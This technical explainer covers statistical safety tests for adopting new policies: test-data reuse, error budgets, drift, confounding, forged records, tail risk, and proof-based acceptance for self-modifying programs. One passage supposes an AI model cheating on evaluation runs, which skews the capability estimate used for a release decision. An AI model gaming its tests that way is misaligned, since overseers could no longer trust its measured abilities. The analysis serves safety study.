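Those runs used a variant, Daedalus2, which never empties the test set. The first round's test data determine whether the first candidate is used, which affects the data collected in the second round and therefore the second candidate. The algorithm then tests the second candidate partly on the first round's test data, so the weighted returns may no longer be unbiased estimates of its performance. Daedalus2 also uses the test data to estimate which policy on the list is best, which adds another, smaller dependence.

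Thomas and colleagues recommend Daedalus2, although their theory covers only Daedalus. In the gridworld, each round added 80 test trajectories. If every round led to an adoption, Daedalus would still have only 80 in round ten, while Daedalus2 would have 800 and a t-test margin about a third as wide. The old data influence the next candidate mainly through the yes-or-no decision to adopt the previous one, so Thomas expects the bias to be small compared with how overly conservative the truncated inequality is. That argument is weaker for the BCa bootstrap, which is not overly conservative. Until the first adoption, Daedalus2 with the truncated inequality is fully safe, because the initial policy has produced all the data.

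Many yes-or-no answers can leak a lot of information about the test data. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tests 50 changes to a prediction model on the same 100 observations. The developer learns only whether each change passed, and after a pass makes another change in the same direction. The original model was the best possible, so every change was for the worse. With each test run at the 10 percent level, at least one inferior model passed in 75 percent of simulations. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, had risen by at least 0.02, although it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

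Fifty tests at the 10 percent level can produce errors even on fresh data, so reusing the test set doesn't account for the whole 75 percent. The simulated developer was also trying to exploit the test set, which Daedalus2 doesn't do. Still, the result shows that one-bit answers alone are not a safeguard.

A valid correction has to cover every model the developer might have proposed after any sequence of answers. For 50 rounds, that is 2^50 − 1 possible tests, or about 10^15. Dividing δ = 0.05 among them raises ln(1/δ) in Hoeffding's inequality only from 3.0 to 37.7, so the test set has to be about 13 times as large as for a single test at δ = 0.05. Collecting 50 fresh test sets, with δ divided by 50, would take 115 times as many observations as that single test.

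### Spreading δ over all future rounds

Fresh data prevent the bias from reuse, but the risk of kδ remains. The standard repair is to allow less error in each successive round:

$$\delta_k=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2k^2},\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\delta_k=\delta .$$

Here π is the number 3.14…, and the schedule's terms add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The chance of ever adopting a bad policy is therefore at most δ, even if the rounds never stop. The table compares this schedule with a constant δ of 5 percent.

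| Round k | Bound kδ with constant δ | Chance of any bad adoption if independent | δ_k under the schedule | ln(2/δ_k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 3.0% | 4.2 |
| 14 | 70% | 51% | 0.016% | 9.5 |
| 20 | 100% | 64% | 0.008% | 10.2 |
| 100 | 100% | 99.4% | 0.0003% | 13.4 |

The last column shows the term used in the truncated inequality. By round 100, this term is about 3.2 times its value in round 1, so keeping the same margin takes about 3.2 times as many test trajectories. A user who knows in advance that there will be 100 rounds can divide δ equally instead, which makes the term 8.3 in every round.

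The schedule only works with bounds that remain valid at very small failure probabilities. The earlier policy fails in 1 percent of cases and otherwise earns a return of 1. About once in 3,100 tries, a sample of 800 trajectories contains no failures, and the t-test then returns a lower bound of 1, which is too high. That hardly matters at δ = 0.05, but in round 100 the schedule allows only one error in about 330,000 tries, and this case alone produces about a hundred times that many. The bootstrap with 2,000 resamples has a problem even sooner. By round 8, δ_k is below 1 in 2,000, so a simple bootstrap would need a cut-off lower than the smallest of its resampled means. Drawing more resamples would supply a cut-off but no new information about rare outcomes.

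A fixed schedule is also wasteful when most candidates are good. Feng and colleagues' 2022 paper uses alpha-recycling, which transfers a test's share of δ to later tests whenever its candidate is approved. This is valid because the aim is to avoid even one error. Approving a good candidate uses up none of the allowance for errors, and once a bad one is approved, the guarantee has already failed in that run, so further errors make no difference to it. In a simulation with 15 rounds and a reused test set of 800 observations, an equal split of δ approved two updates on average, recycling approved 4.5, and versions of recycling that also allowed for the similarity between successive models approved 5 and 5.5.

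### Tolerated losses also add up

The test is meant to permit a loss of up to ζ at each replacement, and reducing δ doesn't stop these losses from adding up. If each accepted policy becomes the next baseline, performance can fall by as much as kζ after k replacements, even if every test is correct. With ζ = 0.01, 20 replacements could lower J from 0.5 to 0.3. This could happen even if the company knew every policy's performance exactly.

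The same problem, which statisticians call bio-creep, occurs in drug trials that only require a new drug to be not much worse than the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Until then, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved only fixed versions of such software, but it was considering automatic updates under rules agreed in advance.

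In one simulation, an update was allowed to reduce either sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) by up to 5 percentage points, provided the other improved. Each proposed update worsened one measure by 2.5 points and improved the other by 1.25, and the two measures took turns. Every update was acceptable compared with the one before it, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. An approval rule that compared each proposed version only with the current one consistently let both measures decline.

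Comparing every update with the original version limits the total loss, but it doesn't protect later gains. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternately worsened and improved. Comparing them with the original did about as badly as approving everything, because even the worse models still compared well with it.

| The new policy must match, within ζ | Lowest J permitted after k replacements | Main drawback |
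|---|---|---|
| The initial policy | J(π₀) − ζ | Later improvements can be lost |
| The policy now in use | J(π₀) − kζ | Small losses accumulate |
| Every policy accepted so far | Best J so far − ζ | Good candidates have more tests to pass |

Feng and colleagues recommend comparing each version with all earlier ones, starting with the oldest and stopping at the first failure. This needs no further reduction of δ, because a bad candidate is accepted only if it passes every test, including the one it should fail. With ζ = 0, comparing with the policy now in use is enough in principle, but then a candidate has to be better by more than the test's margin. A user could instead shrink ζ each round, as with δ, but this takes far more data, because detecting a loss half as large requires four times as much, while halving δ adds only 0.7 to the logarithm.

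They also address what they call "alpha-death", in which a lifetime budget for δ leaves so little allowance for each new test that hardly anything can pass. Their rule instead limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, and each test's allowance is restored once the test leaves the window. Updates can then continue indefinitely, but the limit used in their simulations, 0.2 over 15 rounds, permits about two bad approvals over 150 rounds. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such control also requires data from the same distribution throughout, which is harder to count on the longer the updates continue.

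### Bounds that allow constant checking

A user may also want to repeat the test on a single candidate. For example, a company might recalculate the candidate's lower bound after every new visitor and switch as soon as the bound clears the threshold. But an ordinary 95 percent bound is valid only at a single sample size chosen beforehand. If the candidate is only very slightly worse than the baseline, a t-test repeated indefinitely will almost certainly pass at some point.

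A confidence sequence removes this problem. It is a series of intervals C_1, C_2, …, one for each sample size, such that

$$\Pr\big(J(\pi)\notin C_t\ \text{for some } t\big)\le\delta .$$

With a confidence sequence, the company can check the data whenever it likes, stop early or collect more, and the probability of ever being misled stays below δ. One way to build a confidence sequence is to apply the 6δ/(π²k²) schedule to the checks instead of the rounds. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) gives a more efficient method that uses the imaginary gambler from the betting bound. Ville's inequality covers every moment of the gambler's game, so the bound needs no correction for repeated checks.

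Their gambler can bet on two facts at once. If J(π) is v, then the weighted rewards wr average v, and the weights w always average 1. Each record multiplies the gambler's money by

$$1+\lambda_1(w-1)+\lambda_2(wr-v),$$

where the stakes λ₁ and λ₂ depend only on earlier records and are small enough to rule out bankruptcy. Any value v that makes the gambler rich enough drops out of the interval. Badly chosen stakes make the interval wider but never invalid.

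Karampatziakis and colleagues use this for "gated deployment". The current policy stays in use and collects data while the system tracks a confidence sequence for the new policy's improvement over it, replacing wr with wr − r in the formula. The new policy takes over when the lower limit rises above zero and is discarded if the upper limit falls below zero.

One test used images of handwritten digits, where a policy names a digit and earns a reward of 1 if it is right. The new policy's average reward was about 0.17 higher. At δ = 0.01, gated deployment with a confidence sequence needed an average of 657 records over five runs to establish that the new policy was better. An A/B test, also with a confidence sequence, needed only 440 because on-policy rewards vary less, but 220 of those came from running the new policy before anyone knew whether it was good. Gated deployment needed about 50%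 more records but exposed nobody to an unproven policy. Like the earlier tests of the betting bound, this was a one-step problem.

*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) extends confidence sequences to data from a behaviour policy that changes over time, as it does after every replacement. Each sequence covers only one new policy, which must be chosen before the data used to test it arrive. To test a series of candidates, the user can give each candidate k its own sequence with failure probability δ_k, where the δ_k sum to at most δ. The chance of ever adopting a bad policy is then at most δ, however many candidates there are and however often the user checks each one.

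### Limiting the total loss while exploring

All these methods wait for evidence before they run a new policy. Conservative exploration lets a learner try unproven policies as long as the total cost stays within a fixed share of what the baseline would have earned. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, require that, after every episode k,

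$$\sum_{l=1}^{k}J(\pi_l)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,k\,J(\pi_b),$$

where π_l is the policy used in episode l and α is the share the user is prepared to lose. Because the baseline π_b never changes, small losses can't compound as they do with a moving baseline. The average loss per episode is at most αJ(π_b), however long learning continues.

Before each episode, their algorithm picks the policy with the highest upper confidence bound, which favours policies that might be very good. It then adds up lower bounds for that policy and every policy used so far. If the sum satisfies the constraint, it runs the chosen policy, and otherwise it runs the baseline. The bounds come from truncated importance weights that pool the trajectories of all earlier policies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the constraint holds after every episode, and the performance lost by falling back on the baseline grows only logarithmically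 with the number of episodes. For K episodes and a finite set of policies, the logarithm is ln(π²K²/6δ), which comes from the error schedule described earlier. The theorem assumes that the policies are similar enough to keep the weights from growing too large.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states that a stricter rule, under which the learner never does worse than the baseline, is unattainable. It also warns that an exploratory policy may lead to a bad state from which even the baseline has trouble recovering, so the damage can continue after the exploration ends.

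The cumulative constraint lets a learner accumulate its permitted shortfall from the baseline and use it all at once. Suppose the baseline treatment helps half of all patients and α is 0.1. After 100 patients on the baseline, the expected total is 50 successes, which would satisfy the constraint for 111 patients, so the next 11 could all receive a treatment that always fails. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) instead requires the policy's expected reward to stay close to the baseline's in every episode, so good results for earlier patients can't offset a worse treatment for later ones.

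## Which assumptions fail in practice, and what can be done?

The failure probability δ covers only the risk of an unlucky draw of data, not the risk that one of the derivation's assumptions is false. Collecting more data can make a false assumption more dangerous, because the confidence bound tightens around the wrong value.

### Actions missing from the data

If the old policy never takes some action that the new one would, and returns can't be negative, importance sampling underestimates the new policy's return, so a lower bound on reward remains valid. But if the estimate measures harm, the same underestimate makes the new policy look safer than it is.

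Suppose a clinic has only given a standard dose, which causes side effects in 5 percent of patients. A new policy would give 20 percent of patients a high dose, which causes side effects in 40 percent. The new policy's true rate of side effects is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 12 percent. Every record is of a standard dose and gets a weight of 0.8, so importance sampling estimates 0.8 × 5 = 4 percent. With enough records, a test that allows a rate of at most the present 5 percent would approve the new policy, even though it would more than double the rate.

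Thomas's method for upper bounds avoids this by flipping and shifting the returns so that none is negative, then applying the weights. For the clinic, this means estimating the share of patients who stay well. The estimate is 0.8 × 95 = 76 percent, so at most 24 percent come to harm. This worst-case calculation counts every patient on the untried dose as harmed.

The choice of score matters in the same way for the harm measure g in Thomas and colleagues' Seldonian algorithm. A user could score a trajectory −1 for a side effect and 0 otherwise, or 0 for a side effect and 1 otherwise. Both scores define the same g, because the added constant cancels when the two policies are compared. But on the clinic's data, scores of −1 and 0 give an estimate of g of −0.01, which passes, while scores of 0 and 1 give 0.19, which fails. The true value is 0.07, so the policy should fail.

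With this repair, no number of standard-dose records will bring the bound below 24 percent. The clinic must either rule out the high dose or try it on someone. If it gave the high dose to a random 2 percent of patients, the data would cover the new policy, but each high-dose record would have a weight of 10 and those patients would bear the risk. The method of Prinster and colleagues rules out untried actions automatically, because it caps each action's probability at β times the baseline's before rescaling. An action the baseline never takes stays at zero, so the method can't discover that an untried treatment is better.

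The average importance weight should be close to 1. Here it is 0.8, which means that a fifth of what the new policy would do is missing from the data. Weighted importance sampling hides this gap because it divides by the sum of the weights. Thomas gives an example with two equally likely outcomes, worth 0 and 1, where the data contain only the second. The weighted estimate converges to 1 instead of 0.5, so when actions are missing, the weighted estimate isn't safe even for a lower bound on reward.

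Coverage can also hold in theory but fail in practice. In one of Thomas's gridworld tests, one trajectory had a probability of about 0.5 under the new policy and about 10^−47 under the old one. After 4 million recorded trajectories, even the better estimators' results had barely moved towards the new policy's true performance.

### Hidden reasons for past decisions

Calculating an importance weight also requires the probability with which the old policy chose each action. A website's software can record this number, but for a doctor's decisions someone has to estimate it from the records. Small errors compound, so if every estimated probability is 1 percent too low, the weights are 2.7 times too large after 100 steps. Checking the average weight would reveal that mistake, but not a confounder, which is a hidden cause of both the decision and the outcome.

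Suppose half of a doctor's patients look frail and half look sturdy, and nobody records which. The doctor gives a drug to 20 percent of the frail patients and 80 percent of the sturdy ones. Without the drug, 50 percent of frail patients and 90 percent of sturdy ones recover, and the drug lowers both figures by 5 percentage points. Overall, 67.5 percent of the doctor's patients recover, but only 65 percent would if everyone took the drug.

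The records show only that half the patients took the drug, so an analyst gives each treated patient a weight of 2. Four fifths of the treated patients were sturdy, and 77 percent of the treated patients recovered. Importance sampling therefore estimates that 77 percent would recover if everyone were treated. With 1,000 typical records, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 69 percent, which is enough to approve the policy. With a million records, the bound rises to 77 percent. The average weight is 1 at both sample sizes.

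Hidden information doesn't bias the estimate as long as the recorded probabilities are the ones the doctor used. If the doctor had noted "0.8" or "0.2" beside each decision, the treated patients would have weights of 1.25 or 5, and the estimate would be the correct 65 percent, even with no record of frailty. Few doctors could supply such numbers. A hospital could create them by randomising some treatments, but some patients would then receive a treatment their doctor wouldn't have chosen.

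Sensitivity analysis is the alternative when the old records are all there is. It asks how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, limit the influence with a number Γ:

$$\frac{\pi_b(a|s,u)\,/\,\pi_b(a'|s,u)}{\pi_b(a|s,u')\,/\,\pi_b(a'|s,u')}\ \le\ \Gamma .$$

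Here s is everything on record (the full history, in their version), a and a′ are any two actions, and u and u′ are any two values of the hidden information. Γ = 1 means the hidden information has no influence. In the drug example, the odds of treatment are 4 to 1 for sturdy patients and 1 to 4 for frail ones, so Γ is 16.

For a single decision, the uncertainty concerns the patients who went untreated, because they might have responded worse to the drug than the treated ones did. Applied to the example, the bound of Namkoong and colleagues is

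$$J\ \ge\ 0.5\times 0.77+0.5\times\frac{0.77}{0.77+0.23\,\Gamma}.$$

At Γ = 2 the bound is 0.70, so treating everyone still looks better than the present 0.675. That conclusion fails once Γ passes about 2.4. A simpler bound, which divides the whole estimate by Γ, supports it only up to 1.14. Γ can't be determined from the data, so someone who knows how doctors work has to judge whether an unrecorded sign could multiply the odds of treatment by 2.4. In this example it could, because the true value is 16.

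Confounding gets much worse when it affects every decision. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which a hidden coin flip decides whether the outcome is 1 or 0, and the actions have no effect. The old policy slightly favours action 1 when the outcome will be 1 and action 0 when it will be 0. With Γ = 2, it takes the favoured action 59 percent of the time. The table shows what importance sampling would estimate with unlimited data.

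| Number of decisions | Always take action 1 | Always take action 0 | True value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

Namkoong and colleagues conclude that evaluation is almost always unreliable in such cases, and they restrict their method to problems where hidden information affects one known decision. Their main example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An undiagnosed heart condition can both delay the first antibiotics and make death more likely, but they assume that later treatment follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

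They tested this in a simulator with up to five decisions, comparing policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. When the true Γ was 5, their method still showed that immediate antibiotics were better, and this conclusion held for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. The simpler bound no longer supported it at 1.75. In a second simulation, about speech therapy for autistic children, standard evaluation ranked the worse of two treatment plans higher. Their bound at Γ = 2 showed that hidden information could explain the apparent advantage.

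The method shares importance sampling's weakness on long tasks, with difficulties reported beyond about ten steps. The estimated bound is proven correct in the limit of unlimited data, so a test at a stated δ would also need a margin for sampling error. The method also can't handle the optimisation problem that arises when two or more decisions are confounded. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) addresses tasks that never end and seeks the range of values compatible with the data instead of a single estimate. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) sets up the problem with a hidden part of the state that changes over time and can influence every action.

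### A changing environment

Importance weights contain no transition probabilities because these cancel, but they cancel only if the new policy will run in the same environment that produced the data. Thomas mentions a robot whose joints have worn since it collected its data, and bacteria that have become resistant to a drug since the records began. In both cases, estimates from the old data overstate how well the new policy will perform.

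A gradual change is enough for a worse policy to pass the test. Suppose a discount's click rate fell steadily from 0.16 to 0.08 over a year of records, while the baseline's stayed at 0.10. The discount's average over the year is 0.12, so it would pass a test with enough data even though its click rate is now below the baseline's.

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, test a forecast of performance instead of an average over the past. Their algorithm, SPIN, works as follows:

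1. Use importance weights to estimate what the candidate would have earned in each past episode.
2. Fit a curve through these estimates over time and extend it to the future episode of interest.
3. Flip the signs of the curve's errors at random and refit it, many times over, to measure how uncertain the forecast is.
4. Do the same for the baseline, whose future performance is also unknown.
5. Switch only if the candidate's lower bound is above the baseline's upper bound, with each bound allowed half of the failure probability.

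Forecasting takes more data than averaging. With a straight-line trend and evenly spaced data, the forecast for the end of the record has four times the variance of a simple average, so it needs four times as many trajectories for the same margin. A forecast for a quarter of the record's length beyond the end needs almost eight times as many as the average.

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system in which users' interests followed a seasonal cycle. They compared it with a safety test that assumes a stable environment and with a version of SPIN without a safety test. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method did worse than the baseline, averaged over 1,000 settings of its parameters. The target was at most 5 percent.

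| Method | No drift | Slow drift | Medium drift | Fast drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Safety test that assumes stability | 0.0 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| Forecasts without a safety test | 9.4 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |

The ordinary safety test failed most often when the environment drifted slowly. Fast drift makes the returns vary more, which widens the confidence interval, so the test approves fewer policy changes. Under slow drift the data look stable and the interval stays narrow. A user therefore can't assume that a small change in the environment is harmless. Under slow drift, SPIN improved on the baseline by 0.28, compared with 0.12 for the ordinary test. Without drift, SPIN improved on it by less than the ordinary test did, 0.62 against 0.85.

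SPIN's failure rates slightly above 5 percent are no surprise, because its guarantee holds only as the number of episodes grows without limit. It also reuses its test data. The more serious restriction is that performance must follow a smooth curve of a kind the user has chosen in advance, which excludes sudden breaks such as a damaged robot or a new competitor. A limit on how fast the environment itself changes would be a more natural assumption, but Chandak and colleagues show that it gives very little. If each episode can change the transition probabilities out of any state by a total of ε_P and expected rewards by ε_R, performance can change from one episode to the next by as much as

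$$\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R .$$

With γ = 0.95, rewards between −1 and 1, ε_P = 0.01 and no change in rewards, that comes to 3.8 per episode, where returns can range from −20 to 20.

SPIN also assumes that past actions don't influence how the environment changes, but adopting a policy often changes it. If a shop offers discounts more often, regular customers may learn to wait for them. If a bank starts blocking card payments above £500, fraudsters may switch to payments of £499. Records from before the policy change can't show either response, and no trend in them would predict it.

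One remedy is to include people's response to the policy in the trajectory. The company could treat a year of each customer's visits as one sample, rather than each visit, so that the return includes sales lost when customers wait for a discount. This works only if the old policy sometimes offered the same customer many discounts. The weights also grow with every visit. Another remedy is to introduce the new policy gradually while a random group stays on the baseline. The comparison then uses current data, but it can still mislead. Fraudsters may have no reason to adapt while the new rule covers only 5 percent of cards, and customers who get the discount may tell those who don't.

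### New environments and dependent data

A hospital may also want to use a policy that was tested elsewhere. *Contextualize Me* (2022) describes a family of algorithms that Kostas and others introduced in 2021 for this problem. The algorithms give high-confidence guarantees about how an agent will perform in environments it wasn't trained in. The agent can use a worst-case bound on performance to decide whether its policy is suitable for a new environment.

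When a guarantee must extend to a new environment, each environment counts as one sample, however many trajectories it provides. Suppose researchers use data from a million patients to measure a policy's success rate almost exactly in 30 hospitals. Hoeffding's margin for the average over the whole population of hospitals is still 0.22 at δ = 0.05, because n is 30. With three hospitals, the margin is 0.71, regardless of the number of patients. The hospitals must also be a random sample from the population that includes the new one. Even then, the bound applies to the average over hospitals, so a user who cares about a particular hospital needs a limit on the share of hospitals where the policy does badly.

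The language model test in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* relies on the same assumption, that all prompts come from one distribution. Prompts written to provoke harmful answers come from a different one.

Within a single environment, the usual inequalities require independent samples, but the steps of one long trajectory aren't independent. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, derive a bound that accounts for this dependence using the mixing time, roughly how long it takes for the system's state to stop depending on where it started. If the mixing time were 50 steps, 10,000 steps would be worth about 200 independent observations. They report that the bound gives meaningful certificates for modern learning algorithms on several simulated control tasks. Relying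 on such a bound requires a trustworthy value for the mixing time, which is hard to get if the system has states it seldom enters or leaves.

### False records

The proofs assume that every record is a genuine run of the policy listed with it. Faulty sensors, logging errors and fraud violate this assumption. Ozisik and Thomas found in 2020 that a few false trajectories can defeat safe and Seldonian algorithms.

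In the ten-step example, where the old policy chooses at random between two actions, a trajectory that matches the new policy at every step has a weight of 1,024. Suppose the new policy's true J is 0, and someone adds false trajectories that match it, each with a recorded return of 1. If four of the 1,000 trajectories are false, the average weighted return is 4.1 and the t-test's lower bound is 0.73, so the policy passes any threshold up to 0.73.

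An attacker doesn't need to know which candidate policy the algorithm will test. The search favors policies that give large weights to high returns, so false records in the search set will steer it towards a policy that matches them. Similar false records in the test set will then cause that policy to pass the safety test.

Ozisik and Thomas propose limiting the importance weights so that no single record can move the estimate far. In the example, raising the truncated inequality's lower bound above 0.5 would take 22 false trajectories with a threshold of c = 1,024 and 83 with c = 10. A user can also allow for false records explicitly. If at most k of the n records are false and every weighted return lies between 0 and c, the false records can raise the average by at most kc/n. Subtracting kc/n from a bound such as Hoeffding's therefore keeps it valid, whichever records are false.

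With n = 1,000, k = 10 and c = 10, the allowance is 0.1. But capping the weights at 10 also reduces the contribution of genuine records. A perfect policy, which earns 1 every time, would have an average truncated return of about 0.01 and could never pass. Capping loses little evidence only when the new policy stays close to the old one. If the new policy took the first action with probability 0.55, the largest weight would be 2.6, a cap at that level would remove nothing, and the allowance for ten false records would be 0.026. The user still has to choose k, and can't tell from the data how many well-made forgeries they contain.

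### The wrong measure

Every guarantee so far covers only the quantity the user chose to measure. Thomas quotes a 1964 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that a goal-seeking machine "grants you what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He adds that researchers often adjust a reward over several trials until the behaviour looks right, so they discover that a reward is wrong only after a system has acted on it.

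In the one-visit website example, a new rule with 150 clicks in 1,000 visits replaced a baseline with a click rate of 0.10. Suppose the company's real goal is sales. Under the baseline, 20 percent of clicks lead to a purchase, so 2 percent of visits do. The new rule attracts clicks with a misleading headline, and only 10 percent of them lead to a purchase, so 1.5 percent of visits do. The bound on clicks is valid, but the company loses a quarter of its sales.

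Measuring purchases directly would prevent this problem, but important outcomes are often rarer and slower to appear than ones that are easy to measure. If the new policy instead raised purchases from 2 to 3 percent of visits, confirming any improvement with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 15,000 visits. A less demanding check is to measure the real outcome on a random sample of cases. The sample must come from the new policy because the headline changed the relationship between clicks and sales. The old records would show one purchase for every five clicks, so they would not reveal the problem.

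Sometimes the uncertainty about the measure is much larger than the sampling error. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Suppose a model cheats in some of the test runs. Its estimated horizon might be 10 hours if testers count those runs as failures and 200 hours if they count them as successes. A rule that allowed release only if the horizon was below 24 hours would accept the model under the first scoring method and reject it under the second. A 95 percent confidence interval around either estimate would not reflect this difference, because δ covers the choice of tasks and random variation between runs, while how to score cheating is a decision about what to measure.

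### Rare disasters behind a good average

J is an average, so a policy can raise it and still cause rare disasters. Suppose the present treatment always gives a return of 0.8, and a new one gives 0.9 to 99 percent of patients and 0 to the remaining 1 percent, who die. With enough data, a test on J would approve the new treatment, because its average return is 0.891.

| Measure | Present treatment | New treatment |
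|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 0.80 | 0.891 |
| 5 percent quantile | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Mean of the worst 5 percent | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Mean of the worst 1 percent | 0.80 | 0 |

The 5 percent quantile is the level that only the worst 5 percent of returns fall below. The deaths affect fewer than 5 percent of patients, so this quantile doesn't reveal them any more than the mean does. Conditional value at risk, the mean of the worst cases, does reflect them, but the user has to decide what fraction of cases to average.

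Bounding such measures from old data takes more than applying the usual weights. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) points out that importance-weighted returns correct only the mean. In the ten-step example, a matching trajectory with a return of 1 becomes a weighted return of 1,024, which no patient or user could ever experience, so a quantile of the weighted returns means nothing. The solution is to leave each return as it is and weight how much it counts. The probability that the new policy earns at most ν is

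$$F(\nu)=\mathbb E\big[w(\tau)\,\mathbf 1\{R(\tau)\le \nu\}\,\big|\,\pi_b\big],$$

where the symbol **1** equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The paper's method estimates this function for every ν and puts a confidence band around the whole curve. From the band it derives bounds on the mean, the quantiles and other measures of the distribution. These bounds all hold together, so a user can inspect several without dividing δ among them.

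The formula for F has the same weakness as the harm estimate for the clinic. If the data lack the actions that lead to disaster, the estimated probability of low returns is too small. The fix is to estimate the probability of returns above ν and subtract it from 1. This counts the missing cases as low returns and restores a valid upper bound.

The number of runs needed depends on how rare the disasters are. With 1,000 runs of the new policy itself and δ = 0.05, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard bound for whole distributions, puts the true cumulative distribution at most 0.039 above the observed one. The 62nd-lowest return is then a valid lower bound on the 10 percent quantile. For the 1 percent quantile, the same inequality needs about 15,000 runs to give a useful bound. A test for a single yes-or-no event needs far fewer, since 299 runs without a death are enough to show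 with 95 percent confidence that the death rate is below 1 percent. But those runs have to use the new treatment, and at the rates in the table about three of the 299 patients would die.

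## Can statistical acceptance replace proof for programs that modify themselves?

A program's code is a policy in the broad sense, because it determines what the program does in every situation. A program that edits its own code therefore needs a rule for deciding which edits to keep. The rule matters more for such a program than for a website, because an edit can change the code that evaluates later edits.

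### The Gödel machine's acceptance rule

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program with two parts that run side by side. One part deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms about the hardware, the program's own initial code, the ways the environment may respond, and a utility function u, such as expected total reward over the machine's remaining life. The search produces replacement programs together with proofs about them. The machine runs a replacement only when a proof ends in the statement

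$$u(\text{switch to the replacement now})\ >\ u(\text{keep running the present program}).$$

The right-hand side covers everything the present program might do later, including finding a better replacement. A proof therefore shows that switching now has higher expected utility than continuing the search. The proof also covers every later rewrite that this one makes possible. In a weaker version, ≥ replaces >, and the machine changes itself as soon as it can prove that the change won't lower expected utility.

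Some proofs are easy. For example, the machine may be able to show that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the change, without calculating either utility exactly. But any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove is worthwhile.

Time is the more practical limit. The initial search divides its time among short proof-writing programs in proportion to their prior probabilities. If the right program has 20 instructions, each chosen from ten possibilities, its probability is 10^−20. Even if that program needed only 20 steps to run, a computer running a billion steps per second would take about 60,000 years to complete the search.

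### A proof and a test compared

| | Gödel machine | Statistical safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | This rewrite has higher expected utility than continuing to search | The procedure accepts an unacceptable change with probability at most δ |
| Premises | Consistent, true axioms about the hardware, program and environment | Independent trials that resemble future use |
| Cost | Computing time for the proof search | Trials, and good changes rejected for lack of evidence |
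| Effect of a false premise | The proof may approve a harmful rewrite, and inconsistent axioms can prove anything | The error rate may exceed δ, and more data may not reduce it |

When the environment is uncertain, a proof establishes a claim about probabilities. In the one-visit website example, the baseline's click rate is 0.10. Suppose the axioms are that visits are independent, click rates never change, and the initial uncertainty about a new rule is equivalent to having seen 8 clicks in 100 visits. Schmidhuber's machine can use observations as theorems, so it can add the results of 1,000 visits. If those visits produce 103 clicks, the new rule's expected click rate is 111/1,100, or just over 0.10. If the machine can also switch back later without loss, it can prove that it should adopt the rule.

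Hoeffding's inequality required 139 clicks. A rule with a true rate of 0.10 would get 103 or more clicks about 40% of the time, so the proof is much less cautious than the test. This is because expected utility weighs possible gains against possible losses, while δ limits the chance of a loss. A user could make the machine more cautious by giving losses extra weight in u.

If click rates drift, both methods can approve a bad rule, but the Gödel machine may have more trouble recovering. Schmidhuber describes an environment where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, so the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time. If the axiom about that action is false, the machine has deleted the part that could have found a better program.

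### Errors over a billion rewrites

The main argument for proof concerns long sequences of changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that a self-modifying system should have no significant independent chance of catastrophic failure at each rewrite. If each rewrite fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N rewrites is

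$$1-(1-p)^N\ \approx\ 1-e^{-pN}.$$

If each rewrite has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe, a billion rewrites carry a 63 percent chance of at least one. Keeping the total risk to 1 percent would require a chance per rewrite of about one in 100 billion.

Risk doesn't accumulate across self-modifications when all the proofs use the same axioms. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the axioms or the proof checker are wrong, and that otherwise every proof is sound. The total risk is at most 1 percent, whether the system rewrites itself ten times or a billion times. Yudkowsky aimed to keep the total risk from growing with each change, rather than to reach absolute certainty. He thought proof was feasible for early self-modifications because a computer chip is a highly deterministic environment.

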